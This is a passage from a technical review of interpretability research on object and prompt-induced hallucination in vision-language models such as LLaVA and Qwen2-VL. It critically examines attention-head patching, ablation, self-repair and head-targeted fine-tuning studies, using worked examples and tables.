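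The two studies also find heads in different layers. The driving heads are mainly in the middle and deeper layers, whereas seven of the top ten counting heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL are in the first layer. Ablating a first-layer head can stop it from processing the false number where it appears in the prompt. Patching only the position that produces the answer would miss this effect.

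Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) did patch only that position in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, and the heads they found were in the second half of the network. They showed models a blue strawberry and compared "What color is this strawberry here?" with "What color is a strawberry usually?" In this setup, the image conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, not with a false premise. They copied each head's output in both directions between the two questions, and called a head "promoting" only if patching it moved the answer towards that of the source run in both directions. This test is stricter than patching in one direction, because a patch that merely disrupts the model is unlikely to move the answer towards the source both times.

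### Transfer to attributes, relations and a second benchmark

MMMC also has questions with a false attribute or relation. One is "What is behind the blue trolley?", for a picture in which the trolley is orange. Another is about what grows inside a shed when nothing does. The researchers reused the driving heads they had found with questions about absent objects, and switching them off reduced errors on the attribute and relation questions too.

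The heads also transferred to SemanticConflict, part of a benchmark from *Dissecting Dissonance* (Gao, Gan and colleagues, 2024). Each SemanticConflict question replaces the correct label of an image with a similar object. For example, a picture of an ostrich comes with a question about a kiwi. The images and wording differ from MMMC's, so the heads are unlikely to merely fit quirks of the 256 samples.

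This transfer supports the finding that the heads help the model follow false premises, but it counts against calling them object-hallucination heads, because the trolley is in the picture and only its colour is wrong. A head that supports wrong answers about both a missing ball and a blue trolley is probably responding to the description the model should reject in each question. The counting heads show the same pattern. Ablating them also reduced the copying of false colours, by up to 94%, but accuracy on POPE changed by at most one point because its questions don't assert anything false.

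The researchers also trained detectors on the outputs of each group of heads to recognise when a question conflicts with the image. For attribute errors, the detectors' AUROC was 77% to 89% with the resisting heads and 74% to 87% with the driving heads. The resisting heads gave better results in three of the five models. Even the heads that push the model to ignore the conflict therefore carry information about it.

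### What the difference between two questions can reveal

The study's formula describes ordinary activation patching, although the study calls the method path patching. It replaces a head's whole output and lets every later component respond. Unlike the path patching of Wang and colleagues, this method can't show whether a driving head promotes "green" directly or only through a later head.

Patching can also wrongly flag a head that passes on which object the question is about. Suppose the neutral question is "What color is the dog?" The head will carry "ball" in the misleading run and "dog" in the neutral run. Patching in its neutral output makes the model answer a question about the dog, so "green" becomes less likely. The head then counts as a driving head, although it does the same thing for every question, including those with true premises. Yang and colleagues dealt with a similar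 problem in captions by subtracting each head's effect on grounded words. The equivalent here would be to patch between two questions about objects that are in the picture and subtract that effect from the score.

Both runs use the same image, so only heads whose output changes with the wording can get a nonzero score. A head that wrongly encodes a round shape as a ball whatever the question will score zero, and finding it would require pairs with different images. A driving head can still take its information from the image, because the question can change which parts of the image the head attends to. In the experiments of *PVFH-Bench*, when the question was about an absent lookalike, the model still attended to the similar object that was present, at 93% of the usual level per token during its reasoning. If a question about a ball makes a head pass on the colour of a green frisbee, that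 head would count as driving even though the colour comes from the image. Separating the image and text parts of each driving head's output, as Yu and Ananiadou did for colour questions, would show how common this is.

The score also covers only single-word answers, read off before the model generates anything. In MMMC these answers are often colours or numbers, whereas a caption hallucination names an object. A request to describe the image in detail doesn't mention a bench, so it contains no false premise for a head to act on. The caption may supply one later, since a model that has written "a man sitting on a bench" will treat the bench as given in the next sentence. Driving heads could plausibly contribute to these follow-up errors, but the first mention of the bench needs another explanation. Switching off the driving heads while LLaVA writes captions, and counting first and later mentions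 separately, would test this directly.

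## Changing or removing the image

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) identified the driving and resisting heads using pairs of questions about the same image. The complementary experiment keeps the text fixed and changes or removes the image. If a head's output then changes, the head carries information from the image, either directly or through earlier layers.

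Heads that carry visual evidence can be found by removing the image and seeing which heads' outputs change. Another measurement is needed to tell which word that evidence supports. Suppose the model has written "A plate of food with broccoli and a" about a photograph without a fork. One head might respond to a spoon's handle as if it were a fork, while another correctly passes on information about the broccoli. Both outputs would change if the photograph were removed. The experiment would miss a third head that raises the probability of "fork" because the caption mentions food, since its output would stay much the same.

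*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching in five models to compare each component's effect on correct samples with its effect on hallucinated ones. In LLaVA, 18 components had a clearly larger effect on correct samples, and 30 had a clearly larger effect on hallucinated ones. The components include whole attention modules, so these are not counts of heads. Each component can fall into only one group, so the split doesn't rule out components that contribute to both correct and hallucinated answers.

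### Removing the image altogether

He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, measured how far each head's output moves when the model loses the image. The Vision-aware Head Divergence (VHD) of head *i* in layer *l* is

$$\text{VHD}_{l,i} = \big\lVert A_{l,i}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_V, x_T) - A_{l,i}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_T) \big\rVert_2$$

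Here $A_{l,i}$ is the head's output before multiplication by $W_O$, $x_V$ is the image, $x_T$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the caption so far. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. At the first word of a LLaVA-1.5 description, a few heads had high scores and most barely responded to the image.

VHD measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a head that loses its support for "broccoli" can get the same score as one that loses its support for "fork".

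Removing the image takes away visual evidence, but it also shifts the attention the image received to the text. If a head gave the image 60% of its attention, the text's share rises from 40% to 100%, and the text part of its output can grow by a factor of 2.5. Some heads scored highly only because their output surged without the image, and this shift may explain the surge. He and colleagues set a head's score to zero if both its VHD and the size of its output without the image were unusually high for its layer.

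To link the score to hallucination, the researchers had the model describe 500 images and added up the highest VHD scores in each layer at every word. The totals tended to be lower for hallucinated objects than for real ones. Position in the caption may account for some of this difference, as in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. In one example, they removed the image and had the model continue the description, and it produced almost the same hallucinated content. The text alone was enough to produce that content, so VHD may be unable to find the heads responsible.

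They then tested the link by doubling the output of the half of the heads with the highest VHD in each of 15 layers of LLaVA-1.5, about 240 heads in all. They chose these heads separately for each image, at the first word of the caption. For comparison, they also chose a set of heads from a single sample and used it for every image. The table shows the effect on CHAIRs (%).

| Model | Unmodified | Heads chosen for each image | Heads chosen from one sample |
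|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.7 | 33.3 | 44.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 29.1 | 25.0 | 37.0 |

The average LLaVA-1.5 caption went from 83 words to 81, so shorter captions don't explain that model's improvement. The choice of heads clearly matters, since the fixed set did much worse, and in LLaVA-NeXT it did worse than no intervention. But the fixed set is a weak control because it came from one sample, which makes it neither random nor representative. A list averaged over many images might work better. The results suggest that the useful heads vary from image to image, which would be a problem for any fixed list of visual heads.

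The experiment supports the idea that more visual evidence reduces hallucination, but it doesn't identify the cause of the hallucinated words, because strengthening a head can correct an error that other heads produced. Doubling a head's whole output also doubles whatever it takes from the text. Intervening on half of the heads in a layer also provides little evidence about the few that stood out.

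The result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that raising image attention in the top hallucination heads did not help. Those heads may have had little useful visual evidence to pass on, whereas He and colleagues chose heads because they responded to the image.

### Swapping one image for another

Replacing the image is a milder change than removing it, because the model still receives a normal picture. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) used replacement to study LLaVA-1.5 and an older model, BLIP. They paired pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass, and asked the model to choose between the two animals. Then they copied activations from the puppy run into the goat run and measured how much the logit of "puppy" rose relative to that of "goat".

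Earlier work corrupted the image with random noise rather than using paired images. Noise revealed effects only in the last layer's multi-layer perceptron, while paired images also revealed effects in those of early and middle layers. Noise gives the model inputs unlike those it saw in training, and removing the image may have the same drawback.

The researchers used three kinds of image pairs, in which the two images differed in the content of a scene, the state of an object or the expression on a face. They also ran a version that kept the image and changed the answer options. A head counted as "universal" if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average in every case. In LLaVA, the number of universal heads depended on which position in the prompt the researchers patched.

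| Patched position | Largest average change in logit difference | Universal heads |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option in the question, such as "puppy" | 0.016 | 0 |
| "Assistant:", at the end of the prompt | about 0.4 | 6 |

The six come from the paper's appendix, while its main text lists seven, in layers 16 to 31.

LLaVA predicts its answer from the last position, "Assistant:", so a head's output there can affect the logits directly. A head's output at the word "puppy" can affect the answer only if a later head carries it forward to the last position. Patching the last position therefore favours heads that write the answer or collect information for it, and may miss heads that detect the animal at earlier positions.

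The experiment by Golovanevsky and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that self-attention plays no pivotal role in linking the relevant part of the image to the answer word in LLaVA. When Qian and colleagues later blocked the whole question's access to the image, LLaVA fell to chance on POPE, so the heads at the question's positions are essential for that task. Their contribution may be spread over several tokens and many heads, in which case restoring one head at one token would change almost nothing.

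The universal heads are also unlikely to be the ones that recognise objects. In LLaVA, they mostly reduced attention to a few uninformative image patches and spread it over the rest. They may get the animal's identity from text tokens that had already attended to the animal. The study did not test hallucination, but its findings are relevant to any patching experiment on captions, because a head that matters just before "fork" may have no effect when patched at "broccoli", and vice versa.

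### Separating the image part from the text part

Neither removing nor swapping the image measures how much of a head's support for a word comes from each source. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, did so by switching off only part of a head's output. They split the output by source, as in the scaling test, but counted the system prompt as text. Each part has a multiplier, or gate, which is normally 1. With the image gate written first, setting one gate to zero gives the effect of that part:

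$$\Delta_{\text{img}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta_{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

For captions, $\ell$ is the log probability of the current word. For yes/no questions, it is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Removing the image would enlarge the text part, but switching off the image part doesn't, because the attention weights stay unchanged.

The table gives invented effects on the log probability of "fork" in the caption about the plate.

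| Head | Image part | Text part | Both, if the effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| P | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Q | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Ablating whole heads would rank N first, although most of its support for "fork" comes from the image, perhaps from the spoon. In P, the image part lowers the probability of "fork" but the text part outweighs it. Cheng and colleagues regard this pattern as the hallmark of hallucination. They call it Conflict-B and call the opposite pattern, which appears in Q, Conflict-A.

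To choose among the conflicting heads, they compute the image's share of the total effect:

$$\text{VRI} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{img}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{img}}| + |\Delta_{\text{txt}}|}$$

This Visual Reliance Index is 0.29 for P and 0.67 for Q. In each layer it changes, the method selects the heads with the lowest values, about ten of each kind, and weakens only the text part, multiplying it by 0 to 0.5 in heads like P and by 0.5 to 1 in heads like Q. It leaves heads like N unchanged. The best range for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's popular subset was layers 8 to 19. The method repeats the selection at every generated word, so it produces no fixed list of heads.

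Measuring each effect exactly would take a separate run per head, so the method estimates all of them from one gradient. Both estimates had the same sign as the exact values for 86.7% of 1,600 pairings of a head with a POPE question. In the other 13.3%, the method assigned the head the wrong pattern.

The intervention lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 52.8% to 34.2%. The captions became slightly longer and still covered about 77% of the real objects, so the model didn't simply describe less. But a further test casts doubt on the explanation:

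| Heads with a weakened text part | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8 |
| Conflict-A and Conflict-B | 34.2 |
| Only Conflict-B, like P | 34.7 |
| Only Conflict-A, like Q | 35.2 |

In a Conflict-A head, the text part lowers the probability of the word the model is about to write. Weakening that part should make the word more likely, whether or not the object is in the picture. Yet intervening on these heads alone reduced hallucination almost as much as intervening on Conflict-B heads. Weakening the text part of almost any heads in these layers may therefore produce much of the reduction. Intervening on random heads from the same layers would test this, but the study used random heads only to check the gradient estimates.

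The "text part" also includes more than a language prior. The blocking experiments on POPE showed that the question's tokens pass on information from the image, and this method counts that information as text. A positive text effect can therefore reflect good visual evidence, and weakening the text part can remove that evidence.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the image part had a negative effect in 50.3% of cases on POPE's popular subset, and in 51.5% among the heads with the most image attention. They take this as evidence that a head can attend strongly to the image and still work against the model's decision. But on POPE, a negative effect is a push towards "No", which is the right answer to half the questions, so a head whose image part always supported the correct answer would also have a negative effect half the time. The percentages therefore don't show that attention to the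 image is often unhelpful, though they do confirm that you can't tell which answer a head supports from how much it attends to the image.

### Attention to the system prompt

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, separate the sources by attention rather than by effect. They suspect heads that attend strongly to the system prompt while spreading their image attention thinly, and score each head by

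$$S = m_{\text{sys}} \cdot H_{\text{vis}}$$

where $m_{\text{sys}}$ is the head's attention to the tokens before the image. $H_{\text{vis}}$ is the entropy of its attention within the image, which is highest when every image token gets the same weight. They call the high-scoring heads "risky mediators" and argue that these heads let language priors bypass the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the method selects 45% of the heads in each of layers 2 to 13, or about 180 heads.

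A high score could also mean that a head contributes little. System-prompt tokens often attract attention without carrying much information, so a head that attends mainly to them may have almost no effect on the output, rather than passing on a prior.

Yu and colleagues compared 1,000 faithful samples with 1,000 hallucinated ones. Total image attention was about the same in both. Attention to the system prompt, weighted separately for each head, distinguished them with an AUROC of 82%. The combined score, which includes entropy, also reached 82% with the best 32 heads, so entropy added no clear benefit. Both values would probably be lower on new data, because the weights came from the same samples.

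The intervention subtracts a large constant from all of a selected head's attention scores before the softmax. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so any effect comes from rounding, which can erase some differences between scores and exaggerate others. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 3 and 5, and the constant is 10,000. Sixteen-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the first two scores both become −10,000 and the third becomes −9,992. The first two tokens now get equal weight, while the third gets about 3,000 times the weight of the second, up from about 7 times. The operation doesn't target the system prompt's tokens in particular, although the paper describes it as severing the path from the system prompt.

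In this study, intervening on the selected heads gave higher accuracy and F1 on POPE than intervening on the same number of random heads, across the proportions tested. This suggests that the score identifies better targets than chance, at least for yes/no questions.

The method's overall gains are harder to attribute to those heads. At each word, it runs the model with and without the intervention and adds the two sets of logits. When the two runs largely agree, it gives the modified logits double weight, which roughly triples the differences between logits. The model then samples the likeliest word more often, even if the intervention changed nothing. Always choosing the most probable word in the unmodified model gives a fairer baseline:

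| LLaVA-1.5 | Sampling, unmodified | Sampling, with the method | Most probable word, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE random, accuracy (%) | 85.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| POPE popular, accuracy (%) | 82.5 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| POPE adversarial, accuracy (%) | 76.8 | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| CHAIRs (%) | 57.6 | 46.4 | 50.9 |

On the random subset, the unmodified model does as well as the method when it picks the most probable word instead of sampling. On captions, that change alone accounts for 6.7 points of the 11.2-point drop in CHAIRs. When both used the most probable word, the method still did better on the adversarial subset and on CHAIR. Repeating the random-head control on captions under the same conditions would show whether this remaining advantage depends on which heads the score selects.

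## Ablating heads in groups

The rankings of hallucination heads and driving heads both come from changing one head at a time. This can miss a head if other components compensate for its loss, as might be true of head B in the first worked example. Such compensation is called self-repair, and the usual test for it is to remove several heads at once.

### Two heads that cover for each other

Suppose head R adds 2 to the logit of "fork". Head T, in a later layer, adds nothing when R is active but adds 1.9 when R is ablated. The table shows how ablation changes the probability of "fork", which starts at 0.40, if all other logits stay fixed.

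| Heads removed | Change in the logit of "fork" | Probability of "fork" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.38 |
| T | 0 | 0.40 |
| R and T | −2.0 | 0.08 |

Ablating the heads one at a time gives R an influence score of 0.02 and T a score of zero, but ablating both together lowers the probability by 0.32. Direct readout would find R but not T, because T adds nothing in the intact model.

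Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general rule. If $Y(C)$ is the model's output when a set of heads $C$ is patched, then

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{h \in C}\big[Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{h\})\big] + \sum_{G \subseteq C,\; |G| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(G)$$

The first sum contains the single-head effects, and the second contains an interaction term for every subset $G$ of two or more heads. In the example, the joint fall of 2.0 is the sum of the single effects, 0.1 and 0, and an interaction of 1.9. A group of 20 heads has more than a million interaction terms, and none can be calculated from the single-head scores. Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit.

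A score near zero can also be correct. *The Hydra Effect* contrasts self-repair with erasure, in which a later component cancels whatever an earlier one adds. If T always subtracted exactly what R added, R would have no net effect on the word. Removing R would again change nothing, but removing both R and T would also change nothing.

### Evidence from language models

The 70% figure for compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from *The Hydra Effect*, which removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. The figure applies to the middle layers. Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and part came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less.

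Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in what the head adds to that logit directly. If a head adds 0.5 directly but its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

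Some of this compensation comes from normalization rather than backup. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation, the method behind Yang and colleagues' ranking, can change the size of the stream the most, which is one reason Rushing and Nanda advise against it.

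They also explain that incomplete repair may do limited harm because a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they still stand out after losing much of their score, although borderline components may end up on the wrong side of a cut-off. The hallucination heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B stand out less clearly, because 42 of them score above a quarter of the maximum. A cut-off of 20 heads falls in the middle of that group, so modest differences in self-repair could change which heads are selected.

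Repair can be nearly complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The right name originally led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three main heads that copy the right name changed that lead by only 0.28. Removing those three together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that any score based on one head at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

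They solve this by first removing the known heads and then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. This picked out the eight backups with an AUROC of 94%, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 40%, so the method finds backups for particular heads and not just heads that matter in a damaged model.

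Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They gradually varied the strength of a signal in four text models and measured how later components responded. For 68 of the 81 directions they tested, the response was close to a straight line. Most of these were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the normal model and oppose it less when it weakens. Such opposition seems common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other on ordinary text in five of seven model families, including Qwen2, the base of Qwen2-VL.

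Single-head ablation is misleading mainly when there is a real backup, like T in the table. A counterweight is less of a problem. Suppose R adds 2 to the logit of "fork" and a counterweight subtracts 1.4 in response. Removing R also removes the counterweight's effect, so the logit falls by 0.6, which is R's net contribution. The counterweight is also easy to find, because removing it alone raises the logit by 1.4.

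### Blocking random subsets of heads

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (September 2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues applied group ablation to ten vision-language models. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph in one word, using 200 COCO images for which it had answered correctly. In each blocked head, they replaced only the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 images, so the head could still pass on information from the text but nothing specific to the picture.

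The first experiment blocked one head at a time. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. This alone doesn't show that other heads compensate for the blocked one, because fifty heads that each contributed 2% without interacting would give the same result. In that case, single-head ablation would rank the heads correctly.

To separate the heads' contributions, they blocked a random 75% of the heads 10,000 times for each image. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's logit from which heads are intact:

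$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

Here $x$ has one entry per head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The logit $\pi$ is rescaled to be 0 when all heads are blocked and 1 when all are intact. Each coefficient in $\theta$ estimates how much one head adds to $\pi$ on average across the random subsets, and $b$ is a constant.

Applying the same regression to R and T shows why this helps. If each is intact a quarter of the time, T often works while R is blocked, and the regression gives coefficients of 1.53 for R and 1.43 for T (in logits, without the rescaling), compared with single-head effects of 0.1 and 0. If each is blocked only an eighth of the time, the coefficients shrink to 0.34 and 0.24, because T rarely compensates for R. Kim and colleagues likewise got better rankings when they blocked more than half of the heads.

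On subsets held out from the fit, the linear model explained 82% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 77% on average in every model. Heads may still depend on one another in the intact model, because the held-out subsets also had 75% of the heads blocked. In those subsets, most of the heads that a backup head would compensate for are already blocked.

The important heads, like the hallucination heads, were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some mattered for nearly every image and others only for certain objects. The coefficients were similar for related objects, and rewording the question hardly changed them (the average cosine similarity was 0.95).

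### Why completeness takes more heads

To check the coefficients, Kim and colleagues selected heads from the highest coefficient down and ran two tests. Faithfulness, $\pi(x)$, is the rescaled logit when only the selected heads are intact, so a high value means these heads are enough to produce the answer. Completeness, $\pi(1-x)$, is the same rescaled logit when only the selected heads are blocked. A low value is better because it means the remaining heads can't produce the answer on their own.

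They counted how many heads it took to bring faithfulness above 0.8 and completeness below 0.2. Ranking heads by regression coefficient required fewer heads on both tests than ranking them by single-head ablation, by image attention or at random. The faithfulness test somewhat favours the regression, because the regression was fitted with most heads blocked. The completeness test starts from a nearly intact model, so the regression's lead on that test is better evidence that single-head ablation ranks the heads less well.

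In these models, completeness took many more heads than faithfulness. If the heads' effects added up, the two counts would be about equal, because blocking a set that supplied 80% of the logit would leave 20%. R and T show how the counts can differ. R alone produces the whole effect, so its faithfulness is 1. When R is blocked, T still supplies 1.9 of the 2 logits, so completeness is 0.95, and it reaches zero only when T is blocked as well.

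The gap is therefore the study's best evidence that many heads can supply the same information about the image. It widened with model size, which suggests that larger models have more redundant heads. If the same is true of the heads that drive hallucination, a short list of them will be least complete in the largest models. The adaptive cut had its weakest effects in the two largest models Yang and colleagues tested, although those models differ from LLaVA-1.5-7B in many other ways.

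### Important heads and image attention

A head's coefficient did not clearly correlate with its attention to the image in any of the ten models. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found little overlap between heads that attend to the right image and heads whose output identifies it.

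However, the way Kim and colleagues measured attention may have weakened the correlation. They averaged each head's image attention over all the text tokens, about 20 in the prompt, but they found in a further test that the image information enters almost entirely at the last few tokens, which mark the start of the model's answer. With the most important heads intact, giving only those tokens access to the image preserved 98% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A head that attends to the image only at those tokens could be essential and still have a low average.

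Kadir and Sonntag's results also suggest that the choice of tokens matters. Kim and colleagues ranked image tokens instead of heads, and weighted attention by the importance of each head and text token. With this weighting, the correlation between a token's attention and its importance was 0.70. Image attention averaged over a whole prompt poorly predicts which heads matter, but attention from the right position may predict it better.

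### Do hallucination heads have backups?

The regression results cover only correct answers about a single main object and only the flow of information from image to text, so they don't directly refute the hallucination studies. A head that raises the probability of "bench" because the caption mentions a park would keep doing so if it were blocked from attending to the image, so its coefficient would be close to zero. Blocking the heads with high coefficients might even cause hallucinations. When *Process then Retrieve* (2026) ablated 50 vision heads of PaliGemma-3B together, the captions began to rely heavily on generic language patterns.

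There is also evidence that compensation is limited in some of these cases. Switching off the driving heads as a group lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, and cutting the text attention of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 removed many hallucinated objects from its captions. The clearest case is the counting test in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, where ablating the top heads together almost stopped LLaVA-OneVision from repeating the false number. If heads outside the group had been strong backups, the model would have kept repeating it.

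The objection therefore weakens the claim that a list of heads is complete more than it weakens the claim that the heads on it matter. The hallucinations that remained after Yang and colleagues' cut could come from backup heads that scored near zero, from the parts of the top heads' output that the cut left alone, or from the MLPs.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, note that the output may depend on several heads working together. But to discard unimportant heads, they still replace the heads' outputs with noise one at a time and measure how much the attention layer's output changes. The heads' outputs have only been added together when this change is measured, so the test can't detect whether a head in a later layer compensates.

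As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a regression over random subsets of heads for hallucinated words. Such a study would have to block the heads' whole output, or at least the part from text, and include grounded words for comparison. At the 0.81 hours per image that Kim and colleagues needed on one graphics card, 500 words would take about 400 hours, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

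A harder problem is that removing 75% of the heads entirely would probably leave the model unable to write a sentence. The share removed would have to be much lower, which makes backups harder to find, as the example of R and T shows.

If the regression predicted held-out subsets well and its top heads matched the single-head ranking, compensation would have little effect on the list. The objection would be right if some heads had large coefficients but single-head scores near zero, and if removing them along with the top 20 made hallucinated words much less likely while barely affecting grounded ones.

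The method of Gong and colleagues allows a first check that takes less computation. One could switch off the 20 known heads in LLaVA-1.5, repeat the single-head ablations on the other 1,004, and look for heads whose contrastive score has risen sharply. This would take about as much computation as the original ranking.

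## A 32-head set tested against random heads

Yang and colleagues compared training on selected heads with training on random heads from any layer. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, used a closer control. They trained a small adapter on 32 selected heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and an identical adapter on 32 other heads from the same layers. Only training on the selected heads reduced hallucination. It also made the captions less than half as long, which by itself would lower CHAIR scores.

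### From attention drop to ablation

The researchers had the model describe 200 COCO images and labelled each object word as grounded or hallucinated. They ranked all 1,024 heads by how much less they attended to the image at hallucinated words than at grounded ones. Then they ablated heads one at a time, including some that the ranking had not shortlisted, and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which lie in 19 layers.

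The attention ranking finds heads that behave differently when the model hallucinates. The drop in attention may help cause the error, or it may only reflect that hallucinated words tend to come late in a caption. Ablation tests whether a head's output affects the probability of the wrong word, regardless of where the head attends. The invented numbers below show how the two steps can give different results.

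| Head | Image attention, grounded → hallucinated words | Fall in log probability of hallucinated words when ablated | Fall in log probability of grounded words when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 30% → 12% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| V | 12% → 11% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| W | 25% → 15% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

U has the largest drop in attention, but ablating it changes nothing, so the screen rejects it. Ranking by attention alone would miss V. W passes both steps, although it supports real objects as much as hallucinated ones. The study's screen measured only hallucinated words, so it can't separate V from W. Yang and colleagues' subtraction would remove W. The paper also describes the effect as a change, not specifically a fall, so some of the 32 heads may make hallucinated words less likely.

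Sandhu and colleagues also ran SPIN, an earlier method that has no ablation step and suppresses the heads with the least image attention at each word. With SPIN, CHAIRs rose from 28.0% to 30.3% for captions of at most 64 tokens and fell from 51.3% to 47.5% for captions of at most 128, but both changes could be due to chance. Low image attention alone therefore seems a poor guide to which heads to suppress, although SPIN also differs in that it involves no training.

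### The adapter and its control

The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$, the inner dimension of the product, is 8, and $\alpha$ is 16. The researchers added such products to $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ and trained only the parts that belong to the 32 heads, so training could change both where these heads attend and what they copy.

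Each training example pairs a caption that a person wrote for a COCO image, $y^+$, with a caption of the same image in which the model had hallucinated an object, $y^-$. The loss follows direct preference optimization, whose standard form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y^+)}{P_{\text{old}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y^-)}{P_{\text{old}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

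where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the human caption becomes more probable relative to the model's own. Nothing in it marks which word was wrong. COCO captions are also single short sentences, so the loss rewards brevity along with accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge.

The control was a second adapter, trained the same way on randomly chosen heads. These heads included none of the selected ones but matched their number in each layer. The two adapters were compared on 200 new images.

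| Heads trained | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 selected heads | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 32 random heads, matched by layer | 40.0 | 13.1 |

The random-head adapter did no better than the unmodified model. The difference between 20 and 80 captions out of 200 is about seven standard errors, so the choice of images can't explain it. The choice of layers can't explain it either.

The result could still depend on the choice of random heads, because the study used only one random set. Under the ranking test that Kadir and Sonntag use, a selected set that beats a single random set has a *p*-value of 1/2. This matters more when random sets vary widely, and Kadir and Sonntag found that the variation differs greatly between interventions. When they blocked heads from attending to the image, the layer-matched random sets averaged close to zero in every setting. When they forced heads to attend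 to one part of the image, single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no selected set reliably beat its random counterparts. No one has measured the spread for trained adapters. Testing a few more random sets would show whether 40% is typical.

The control also doesn't show why the selected heads differ from random ones. The random-head adapter was trained on the same pairs, which favour short captions, yet its CHAIRs did not fall, and it probably didn't learn to produce shorter captions either. Training the selected heads may therefore be more effective for changing caption style in general, including length.

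The study doesn't report caption lengths for the control, but the CHAIR scores give a rough estimate of how many objects the captions mention. If each caption with a hallucination contained exactly one absent object, the selected-head captions averaged about 1.9 object mentions (0.100 divided by 0.054) and the random-head captions about 3.1. This fits the suspicion that training shortened the captions only when it was applied to the selected heads.

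### Two different scores for the selected heads

The main test used 400 other images and included a "grounding controller", which makes object words less likely when the selected heads attend weakly to the image.

| Condition | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Adapter | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Controller | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| Adapter and controller | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

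Here the selected-head adapter has a CHAIRs of 26.5% rather than 10.0%. The gap is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Harder images in the main test aren't the reason, because the unmodified model did slightly better on them (37.0% against 40.0%). A different limit on caption length isn't the reason either, because the adapter's CHAIRs was 22.3%, 26.5% and 22.3% with limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens.

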